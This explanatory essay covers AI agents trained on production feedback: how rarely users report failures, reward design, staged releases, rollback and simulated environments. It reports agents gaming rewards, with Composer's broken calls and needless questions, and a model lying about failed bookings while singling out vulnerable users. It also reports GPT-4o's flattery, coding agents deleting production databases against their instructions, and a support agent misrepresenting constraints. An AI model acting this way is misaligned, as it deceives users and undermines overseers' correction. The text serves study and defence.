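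How often users notice failures also depends on the kind of work. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and are ready to argue. In creative writing, the model more often produced something plausible that wasn't what the user wanted, and neither the user nor the model pointed it out.

Agents also fail in ways that are harder to see, because the user often gets only the final message. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose database query runs without errors but groups the sales by the wrong category. In another example, the agent says it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them. The manager who asked for the figure sees a number that looks fine, but an engineer can find the mistake by comparing the agent's explanation with its query, since the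 trace holds both.

Wu's assistant sometimes turned an error into a convincing story. A bug saved a web server's error page in a file that should have held news, and the model used it to write an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The 22 incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and people found about 70% of them by reading the output as a user would. Wu studied only one system, which he runs himself, and classified the incidents with help from Claude. His list omits failures that nobody has found yet, so the true delays are probably longer.

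People may keep using an agent that fails them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined online posts about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A finished run and an empty one could look the same, and one user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on". These users rarely gave up on the agent. They changed the model or gave the agent less to do. If users stop bringing hard tasks, the agent's success rate in the logs can rise over time even though the agent hasn't improved.

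### People and harms outside the log

Some of the people an agent affects never take part in the conversation, so they can't rate it. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which the model called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. If the shop's agent gives a customer's address to an abusive former partner who knows the right email address, the former partner may well rate the conversation highly.

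Other harm appears after the user has given feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements, and many of these users expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

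This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked. The evidence also depends on people returning to the same conversation to report what happened, so someone who regrets a message but never mentions it to Claude counts as a satisfied user.

Privacy also limits what developers can learn. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't connect advice a person received in one conversation with consequences the person described in another. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the conversation is shared with Anthropic and kept for longer, which is why the study of trends used rated conversations. The long-term record therefore covers only people who rate conversations, and they may differ from other users. In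 the shop, if most business customers refuse to let their data be used, the agent will learn little about bulk orders, even if it handles many.

### How often users give feedback, and how noisy it is

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how often professional programmers at Google rated the company's internal coding assistant. They randomly sampled 372 people who used it over nine weeks in spring 2025. These programmers had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it left out anyone who tried the assistant a few times and gave up.

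Ratings are rare elsewhere too. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback, and earlier evidence that asking for it too often can make people less satisfied.

Nam and colleagues then looked for feedback in the programmers' messages. They used a model to classify each follow-up message as positive, negative or neutral, and it found praise or frustration in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. About seven in eight of these were negative. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for complaints, so the researchers added a step to separate the programmer's own words from the pasted text. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

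Programmers who sounded more negative in one four-week period were only slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, with a correlation of 0.15, so a developer could learn little from users' tone about who was going to leave. Conversations with negative messages lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so length may be a useful sign that someone is struggling.

The rarity of feedback matters more because the people who give it aren't typical. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 90% of 1,000 conversations, and that 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop receives nine good ratings and five bad ones, which suggests a success rate of 64%. If a redesigned page then doubles the number of satisfied customers who leave a rating, the apparent rate rises to 78% even though the agent hasn't changed.

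Liu and colleagues found a more troubling bias in public conversations. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers read them and found that users often praised the model for answering a request it should have refused. Training a model on what users praised would reinforce some of those answers.

They also tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. A stronger model rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch. An automated scorer that could see the complaint preferred the rewrite that used it only 48% of the time, and a scorer that couldn't see it did so 19% of the time. Most of the improvement over the original answers therefore came from using a better model. Training on the complaints helped with short questions that people had written for a benchmark,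 but not with longer and more complex ones.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Training on production data can also reward unwanted behaviour. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit how Cursor turned user behaviour into rewards.

In the first, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. These calls could never earn a negative reward because Cursor was discarding examples with invalid calls, which seems reasonable since a malformed command contains no code to judge.

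Training never included broken calls, but it could plausibly have encouraged them by discouraging the alternatives. Suppose success receives +1 and failure −1, and Composer fails 80% of the time on a type of hard task. Its genuine attempts average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which training never discourages. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then receive −1, so a genuine attempt would be the better choice even on a hard task.

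The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, since it wouldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't just penalise questions. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a bad choice, and without a correction the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, and the behaviour stabilised.

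In both cases, the model could avoid a bad reward by not doing the work. This is a general risk when developers score only completed attempts. If the shop measures mistakes per refund, an agent can improve its score by finding reasons to refuse refunds.

### Training on users' approval

User approval can be the wrong target. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment with Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one, then trained the chatbot on that prediction together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

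Han and colleagues gave real users three versions of the model that differed in how much weight the hearts had. Compared with a version that ignored them, a small weight increased Love Reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. When training optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. They summarise the method as maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their automated scores for both fell in the two versions that used the hearts. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

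An earlier experiment with simulated users produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on ratings from these users. In each round, the model held conversations, another model rated them as a user might, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations became thumbs-up and thumbs-down training examples. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

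One of the four settings resembled an agent's work. A user asked for a restaurant or travel booking, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. After training, the model told users the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of making one. In the other settings, it supported users' wishes to take drugs, encouraged users to do harmful things they were hesitating over, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

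Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging heroin use, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed group of users in the setting where users discussed their personal problems. Only 2% of them responded well to harmful encouragement, and the model had notes about each user's character that could reveal which users these were. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

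The mathematics shows why a small minority can be enough. If q is the share of susceptible users, the model's average reward is

J = (1 − q) × J(other users) + q × J(susceptible users)

When the model can tell the groups apart, it can improve the second term without affecting the first, so harmful behaviour towards susceptible users increases its reward for any q above zero. A smaller group slows learning because it provides fewer examples. When the model can't tell the groups apart, it has to treat everyone the same way, so harmful encouragement increases its reward only if the total gain among susceptible users exceeds the total loss among the rest. At q = 2%, the gain per susceptible user would have to be more than 49 times the loss per other user. Personalisation, such as a stored note about each customer, therefore makes this targeting much easier.

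One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety data into the training data. This had little effect on the behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests would have been little help even without the safety data, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

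The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful, apparently by extrapolating from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

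This is now an older result, from small models and simulated users instructed to reward bad behaviour. It shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many there are. Later work supports parts of it. Han and colleagues showed that real users' approval can rise while other measures of quality fall, and Sharma and colleagues showed that real people give above-average ratings to conversations that could harm them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which people slightly prefer answers that accept their assumptions, this preference becomes a rule that agreement is good, and training then strengthens the rule. It proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the normally trained one without letting sycophancy exceed its level before that training.

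Some evidence points the other way. Many developers train on a preference model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model didn't have the bias found in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. None of these later studies found a production model that had learned to single out vulnerable users.

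### When users catch the agent

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains in production, because the model could exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas in production, they write, "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt becomes a bug report. Williams and colleagues trained a model with very forgiving simulated users, and it learned to deceive them.

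The two positions are compatible, because Jackson and colleagues say a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That depends largely on whether users can see the harm when they give feedback.

| What the agent does | What the user sees at the time | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that crashes | The crash | A complaint or an undone edit |
| Asks an unnecessary question | A reasonable-looking question | Often none |
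| Invents a restaurant booking | A confirmation | Approval, until the evening of the meal |
| Refunds £105 for a £40 lamp | Extra money | Approval |

Cursor's argument is strongest for the first row, because programmers can run the code, usually do so soon, and bear the consequences if it fails. The argument is weaker for Cursor's own second case, since the company caught the excess questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints. It is weaker still for code with a security flaw that nobody will discover for a year. In the booking case, Williams and colleagues expect users to find out about the lie eventually, but only after the model has received a thumbs-up. Seeing the mistake isn't always enough either, since the customer in the refund case can see it but has no reason to object.

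If the harm shows up late, a developer can wait longer before scoring a trace, though this slows learning. If the user can't see the harm or doesn't mind it, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user. The booking tool's error message was in the trace, so a simple program could have compared it with the model's claim of success. That program would not have caught the model talking people out of booking. To catch that, a developer could track how often the agent completes the job at all, as Cursor did.

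Overall rates can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose 80% of customers who ask for a booking normally get one, and an agent begins to turn away every customer in a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of the total. The overall rate falls only to 78.4%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. The group's own rate falls from 80% to zero, but the developer will see that only if they know which customers to look at separately.

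## Why harmful behaviour can reach users before it is corrected

A developer who learns from production corrects a failure only after it has happened to a user. Someone then has to notice and report it, an engineer has to find and fix the cause, and the developer has to release the fix. The agent stays in use during this time, so more users run into the same failure.

Suppose the imagined shop's agent sometimes refunds one item when a customer has returned two. The customer may notice the missing money on a card statement and write to complain. An employee refunds the difference and closes the ticket. After several similar tickets, someone suspects the agent and asks an engineer to investigate. The engineer reads the traces, finds that the refund tool drops the second item, fixes the tool, runs the test suite and releases the new version. Faster retraining or coding would shorten only the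 engineer's part of this process.

### Counting the failures before a fix

A simple model gives the number of people affected. Let λ be the number of failures per day, r the share of failures that users report, k the number of reports it takes before the developer acts, and D the number of days needed to diagnose, fix and release. Then

expected failures before the fix = k/r + λD

The first term covers the failures that occur before anyone acts. If users report one failure in 50, it takes an average of 50 failures to produce one report and 250 to produce five. The second term covers the failures that occur while the developer works on the fix.

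Suppose the shop has grown to a million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 ends in a short refund, so λ is 10 failures a day. Customers report 2% of these, and the shop acts after five reports. The first term is then 5/0.02 = 250 failures, which take 25 days to accumulate. If the fix takes another five hours, as long as one of Cursor's retraining cycles, it adds 10 × 5/24, or about two more failures.

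Almost all the harm in this example occurs before anyone starts on a fix. On average, cutting the repair from five hours to one would spare fewer than two customers, while raising the share of failures reported from 2% to 4% would spare 125. Actual results could differ widely from these averages because there are so few reports. The number of failures before the fifth report has a standard deviation of about 110, so it could reach 400 by chance.

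The first term doesn't depend on λ, so a rarer failure takes longer to notice but affects the same number of people before the fifth report. The speed of the fix matters much more when failures are common. If one task in 100 went wrong, the first 250 failures would take only 36 minutes, and about 2,080 more would occur during a five-hour fix.

The model assumes that every failure is equally likely to be reported, that staff recognise the five reports as one problem, that the first fix works, and that reports arrive immediately. If reports arrive L days late, the delay adds λL failures. For example, if customers waited 20 days for a card statement before reporting, the delay would add 200 failures to the 250.

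Mistakes that users like take far longer to detect from user reports. If one customer in 10,000 reports being refunded too much, the shop will receive five reports after 50,000 failures. At ten failures a day, that takes almost 14 years. The shop could act on a single report instead of five, but some complaints are mistaken, so its engineers would spend more time investigating problems that don't exist.

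### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows how user feedback can lead developers to approve a harmful change before launch. The model was running as a chatbot in ChatGPT, but its release process resembled an agent's. The main source is OpenAI's own fairly candid account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

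Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

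Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.

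The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to be rated well whether or not its answers were good for people.

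| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watches early use and feedback, and by Sunday it is clear that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
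| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Because the failure was common and the audience so large, λ was very large and every hour of delay mattered. OpenAI could change the instructions overnight, but it spread the full rollback over a day to keep the service stable. It has not said how many people talked to the updated model or how many acted on its advice.

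The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch. It had expected this change to be minor and had not publicised it, so it also promised to announce subtle changes in future. The shorter statement added that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

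Letting testers' doubts block a launch is the most useful of these promises, because it would have applied directly in April. Tests for sycophancy should catch the same failure again, but not failures that nobody has thought to test for. Volunteers might help less, since they could enjoy a flattering model as much as the people in the A/B test did. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than immediate ratings, but it takes longer to measure, so a harmful version could stay in use while the developer waits for evidence.

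### Actions that retraining cannot undo

OpenAI stopped its chatbot's flattery by restoring an earlier version. With an agent, the developer may also have to repair what the agent has already done. For example, if an agent deletes a database, retraining can make it less likely to do so again but won't restore the lost data.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task when it tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting the data. It did not ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records. Crane confirmed two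 days after the incident that the data had been recovered.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent a delete command to Railway's programming interface. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed. Users who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Crane believed that the backups were gone too. Railway says that the command only made them look unavailable, and that it keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

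The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without approval, but nothing outside the model enforced its rules, and the token allowed the deletion. Afterwards the agent wrote a message listing the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. That message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake without having access to its cause.

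Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025, the cause of which is disputed. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI. It says the incident affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and it denies a reported second outage.

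These explanations are compatible, since a badly configured role can give an agent access that it then misuses. Amazon also says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In the model above, r was zero, so a feedback loop triggered by complaints would never have started. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

In another case, Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, affecting records on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur testing the agent recovered the data later. In both database cases, recovery depended on copies or recovery tools outside the agent, and the agent's ability to learn from the mistake made no difference.

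A payment may be harder to recover than a database, because money that someone else has spent can't be restored from a backup. It may also be unclear who bears the loss. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when an AI agent makes a financial mistake. Large US banks are warning customers that they could be held responsible for such mistakes, according to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026). Some customers have already given agents their banking passwords, often against their bank's terms of service, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The banks don't control these agents, so they can't test them or roll them back.

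### Releasing a new version to a few users first

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands the release if the results are good. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting at 1–5% of traffic while watching customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent hands a conversation to staff. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting at 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if the measurements get worse. These figures come from working practice, and neither source derives them from a measured reduction in harm.

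The table uses the exposure model to show where staging helps, comparing a full release with a release to only 5% of the shop's customers. Both cases still assume 2% reporting, five reports and a five-hour fix.

| Failure rate | Customers on the new version | Time to the fifth report | Failures by then | Failures during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 36 minutes | 250 | 2,083 | 2,333 |
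| 1 in 100 | 5% | 12 hours | 250 | 104 | 354 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 25 days | 250 | 2 | 252 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 500 days | 250 | 0.1 | 250 |

Staging cuts the harm from a common failure by about 85%, because fewer customers are exposed while the shop works on a fix. It helps even more when reports arrive late. A one-day delay in each report would add 10,000 failures to a full release but only 500 to a staged one. Staging makes almost no difference for the rare failure. Nobody would run a trial for 500 days, and a two-day trial may not include the failure, so the shop would then release the version to everyone.

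A trial also has to measure something that would show the harm. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the results were favourable. The shop's five-star ratings would likewise be higher for a version that refunds too much. Comparing the average refund per order would reveal the excess refunds if they happened often enough.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out rules for such a trial. Before it starts, the developer should choose the criteria for success, decide when to stop the trial, and state who has the authority to stop it. The shop might decide to stop if refunds per order rise by 5%, and let the engineer on duty at night do so without calling a manager. The new version must also not change during the trial, because if it rewrites its own notes halfway through, the version that finishes is not the one that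 passed the tests.

This rule conflicts with rapid learning from production. A 24-to-48-hour trial lasts as long as about five to ten of Cursor's five-hour training cycles, so a developer can't give every version such a trial before the next replaces it. Frequent updates correct known problems faster but leave less time to discover what each update has broken.

Staging also prolongs the harm when the new version is a repair. If the shop gives its corrected refund tool to only 5% of customers for two days, the other 95% keep the faulty one, and about 19 more of them receive short refunds. The shop has to weigh those 19 against the risk that the repair is worse than the original fault. It might reasonably skip the trial for a one-line correction to a tool, but a retrained model's behaviour could have changed anywhere, so the trial would be worth the 19 short refunds.

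Changing conditions can also distort the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that staged release is standard for ordinary software but has had little formal study for models whose data are shifting. Developers often retrain a model because conditions have changed, and the same change can corrupt the new version. If a courier's broken tracking feed makes delivered parcels look lost, an agent retrained on that week's traces may learn to refund too readily. Running the old and new versions at the same time is better than comparing this week with last week, because both versions then face the same customers and faults. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a commercial tool for such comparisons.

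### Running a new version without letting it act

Shadow running lets a developer test a new version of an agent on live requests before any user depends on it. The current agent continues to serve the user, while the new one receives the same input and the system records what it would have done. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulated tests and before a limited release.

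In the shop, the current agent might refund £40 for the broken lamp while the shadow version proposes £105. An engineer can see the disagreement without the shop losing any money. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests the same method for high-risk uses in clinical software, so that staff can check a model's accuracy without putting patients at risk. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reasonably suggests that a small live trial may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents, while shadow running or human approval may suit one that changes records.

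The developer pays to run two agents for every task and has to prevent the shadow version from taking real actions. The shadow version can safely look up an order, but its refund command must be blocked, and the harness has to return a simulated result for the task to continue. The customer also responds only to the current agent, so, as with old logs, any new question the shadow version asks gets no reply. Shadow running is therefore better for checking a single decision than a long conversation.

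A disagreement also doesn't show which version is right. If the two versions differ on 1% of the shop's million daily tasks, staff would have 10,000 cases to examine each day and could realistically read only a sample. Comparing the versions also misses any mistake that both make.

### Approval and delay

Requiring a person to approve certain actions can prevent harm even when the model has a fault that testing missed. Software has to enforce this requirement, because PocketOS's agent was instructed to ask first and acted anyway.

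The staff time needed depends on how many actions require approval. Suppose the large version of the shop pays 100,000 refunds a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take 833 hours a day, the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. If 2% of refunds exceed £200, checking only those would take about two people. But the agent would still pay the £105 refund for a £40 lamp without anyone checking it, because it is below the £200 limit.

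If every refund needed approval, reviewers would also rarely see a bad one. With ten bad refunds a day shared among 104 people, each reviewer would see one about every ten working days, after approving thousands of correct ones, and could easily start approving refunds out of habit. Reviewers would need to see the customer's complaint and the item prices too, because they can't find the mistake from the refund amount alone.

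Approval is more practical when few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Developers can also limit what an agent can do. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of agents that diagnose problems in product recommendations. The agents can read the company's data but not change it, they write code only in an isolated copy, and a named person is responsible for every change that ships. That responsibility gives the reviewer a reason to check properly, though engineers still have to review and release each change.

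Some systems instead let the agent ask for help when it is uncertain. The customer-support agent in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* transfers a conversation to staff when it can't retrieve the data it needs, has no routine for the situation or has low confidence in its answer. This requires less review than checking everything, but it misses mistakes the agent is confident about, such as the £105 refund, where the agent had all the data and the tool accepted the amount.

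A delay can make an irreversible action reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that deleted data remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway must store the data for longer, and the delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The shop could hold each refund for a day and check the batch before paying, but every honest customer would wait a day longer for their money.

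### Monitoring and rollback

Live monitoring can detect failures without waiting for complaints. Suppose the shop writes a program that compares each refund with the items the customer returned, and it catches half of the short refunds. With r at 50%, the shop gets five reports after ten failures instead of 250, and notices the problem within about a day instead of 25 days. If the program is accurate enough for the shop to act on the first alert, the shop can respond after two failures on average.

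*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for unusual patterns of tool calls as well as individual errors, and connecting alerts to automatic rollback. A sudden rise in refund calls might reveal a fault that isn't obvious in any single trace. But the rise could also come from a defective batch of lamps, in which case automatic rollback would remove a good agent on the shop's busiest day. The survey also warns that logs can leak private information, so developers need to redact them and control who can read them.

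An alert helps only if someone has time to act on it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for an engineer to read a message and intervene. Actions like this need a check that runs before the tool does and can block it. The shop's comparison program could check refunds this way, but it would slightly delay every refund and wrongly block some. Monitoring after the event is more useful for gradual problems, where stopping the agent still protects most of the people it would have affected.

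Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent shortens D because nobody has to understand the fault first. In the common-failure example, replacing a five-hour fix with a ten-minute rollback would reduce the failures after the fifth report from 2,083 to about 69. The developer has to keep the earlier version ready to run, with compatible tools and stored notes. Otherwise, the shop might restore last week's model but leave it reading the bad notes that this week's model wrote. Rolling back also removes any improvements in the new version.

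Sometimes the shop has no good earlier version to return to. If the refund tool has always dropped the second item, every earlier agent has the same fault. If the courier has changed its tracking service, an older agent may do worse than the current one. The shop then has to withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds and pass those requests to staff until it has a fix. Meanwhile, customers wait longer and employees have more work.

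Restoring the agent also doesn't correct the mistakes it has already made. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording which version ran, when it ran, how much work it handled and what the developer did to compensate for any harm. With those records, the shop can search its traces for every refund that left out an item and pay the roughly 247 customers who were owed money but hadn't complained.

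## How agents are trained and tested in simulated environments

Mistakes in a simulated environment have no real-world effects, so the developer can let an agent repeat a mistake many times and keep changing the agent until the mistake stops.

### The parts of an environment

A simulated environment for the shop's refund agent has six parts.

| Part | In the simulated shop |
|---|---|
| Task | A customer wants her money back for a broken lamp |
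| Starting state | A database with one order, a lamp at £40 and a kettle at £65, delivered six days ago, and no refunds |
| Tools | Copies of the customer, order and refund tools, which read and change only this database |
| User simulator | A language model with private instructions: the lamp is broken, the kettle works, give your email address if asked |
| Verifier | A program that compares the final database with the correct one |
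| Reset | A command that restores the starting state |

The starting state also needs a fixed date. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the simulated clock follows the real one, the correct answer to this task will change in less than a month.

The agent should see only what it would see in production. To that end, *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, requires that the simulated user act only on what it has seen, that the verifier never guide the agent during the run, and that the state of the business change only through the agent's actions and the passage of time. If the simulated user could read the tool calls, it might object to a £105 refund before the agent paid it, which a real customer could not do. These rules do not address whether simulated customers otherwise behave like real ones.

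Writing tasks by hand is slow, so developers generate many of them automatically. *CARE* generates them from the company's policy. Whenever the policy changes, a program lists the situations the policy distinguishes and writes a test case for each. In the shop, these might be one broken item, a whole broken order, a late return and a lost parcel. *AutoBuddy* (2026) instead generates a whole organisation, with staff, accounts and projects, and works out the correct final state of each record from the organisation's data and rules. Before any agent runs, an automatic check confirms that each request states everything its answer depends on. Without such a check, a task in the shop could leave out whether the kettle works, and so have no single correct refund.

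### Checking the final state

For the broken lamp, the verifier compares these records:

| Record | At the start | Correct result | After the £105 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on this order | None | One, of £40 | One, of £105 |
| Order status | Delivered | Partly refunded | Fully refunded |
| Everything else | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Two records differ from the correct result, so the attempt scores 0, even if the simulated customer was pleased. An attempt that ends in the correct state scores 1, regardless of the steps the agent took. The developer has to decide which differences matter. For example, two refunds of £20 would give the customer the right total, but an exact comparison would score the attempt 0.

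An agent can also leave the database in the correct state while telling the customer something false. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment at Uber AI Solutions in which a customer-support agent can look up orders, pay refunds, send replacements and lock accounts. With a reward based only on the outcome, the agent misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward. In the shop, the agent might correctly refund £40 but tell the customer that the shop never refunds kettles. Training only on the outcome would reinforce that false claim along with the refund.

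Arora and colleagues therefore added further checks. One compares factual claims in the agent's answer with what the tools returned. Another counts the records before and after the agent acts, to catch an agent that creates spurious ones to earn a reward. The score also penalises repeated tool calls and calls that return errors. They don't report how many episodes the 40% figure is based on or how much the new checks helped.

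### Training on repeated attempts

The reset lets the developer run the same task many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose that in eight attempts at the lamp task, the agent refunds £40 twice and £105 six times. A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group:

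A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. The advantage A is therefore

- for a success, (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- for a failure, (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

For each attempt, training takes gᵢ, the change to the weights that would make that attempt more likely, and multiplies it by the attempt's advantage. This makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

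Comparing attempts also helps when one score covers a whole conversation. Suppose all eight attempts began with the same request for an email address. Training encourages that request twice with a weight of 1.73 and discourages it six times with a weight of 0.58, so the effects cancel. The remaining effect comes from differences between the good and bad attempts, which here are mostly in the amount of the refund. Some differences are due to chance, so if both successful attempts happened to open with an apology, training would encourage apologies until other groups corrected it.

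If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups (0.99 to the eighth power). Tasks are therefore most useful when the agent sometimes succeeds, and developers adjust the mix of tasks as it improves. Later in Composer 2's training, Cursor chose harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns an attempt took.

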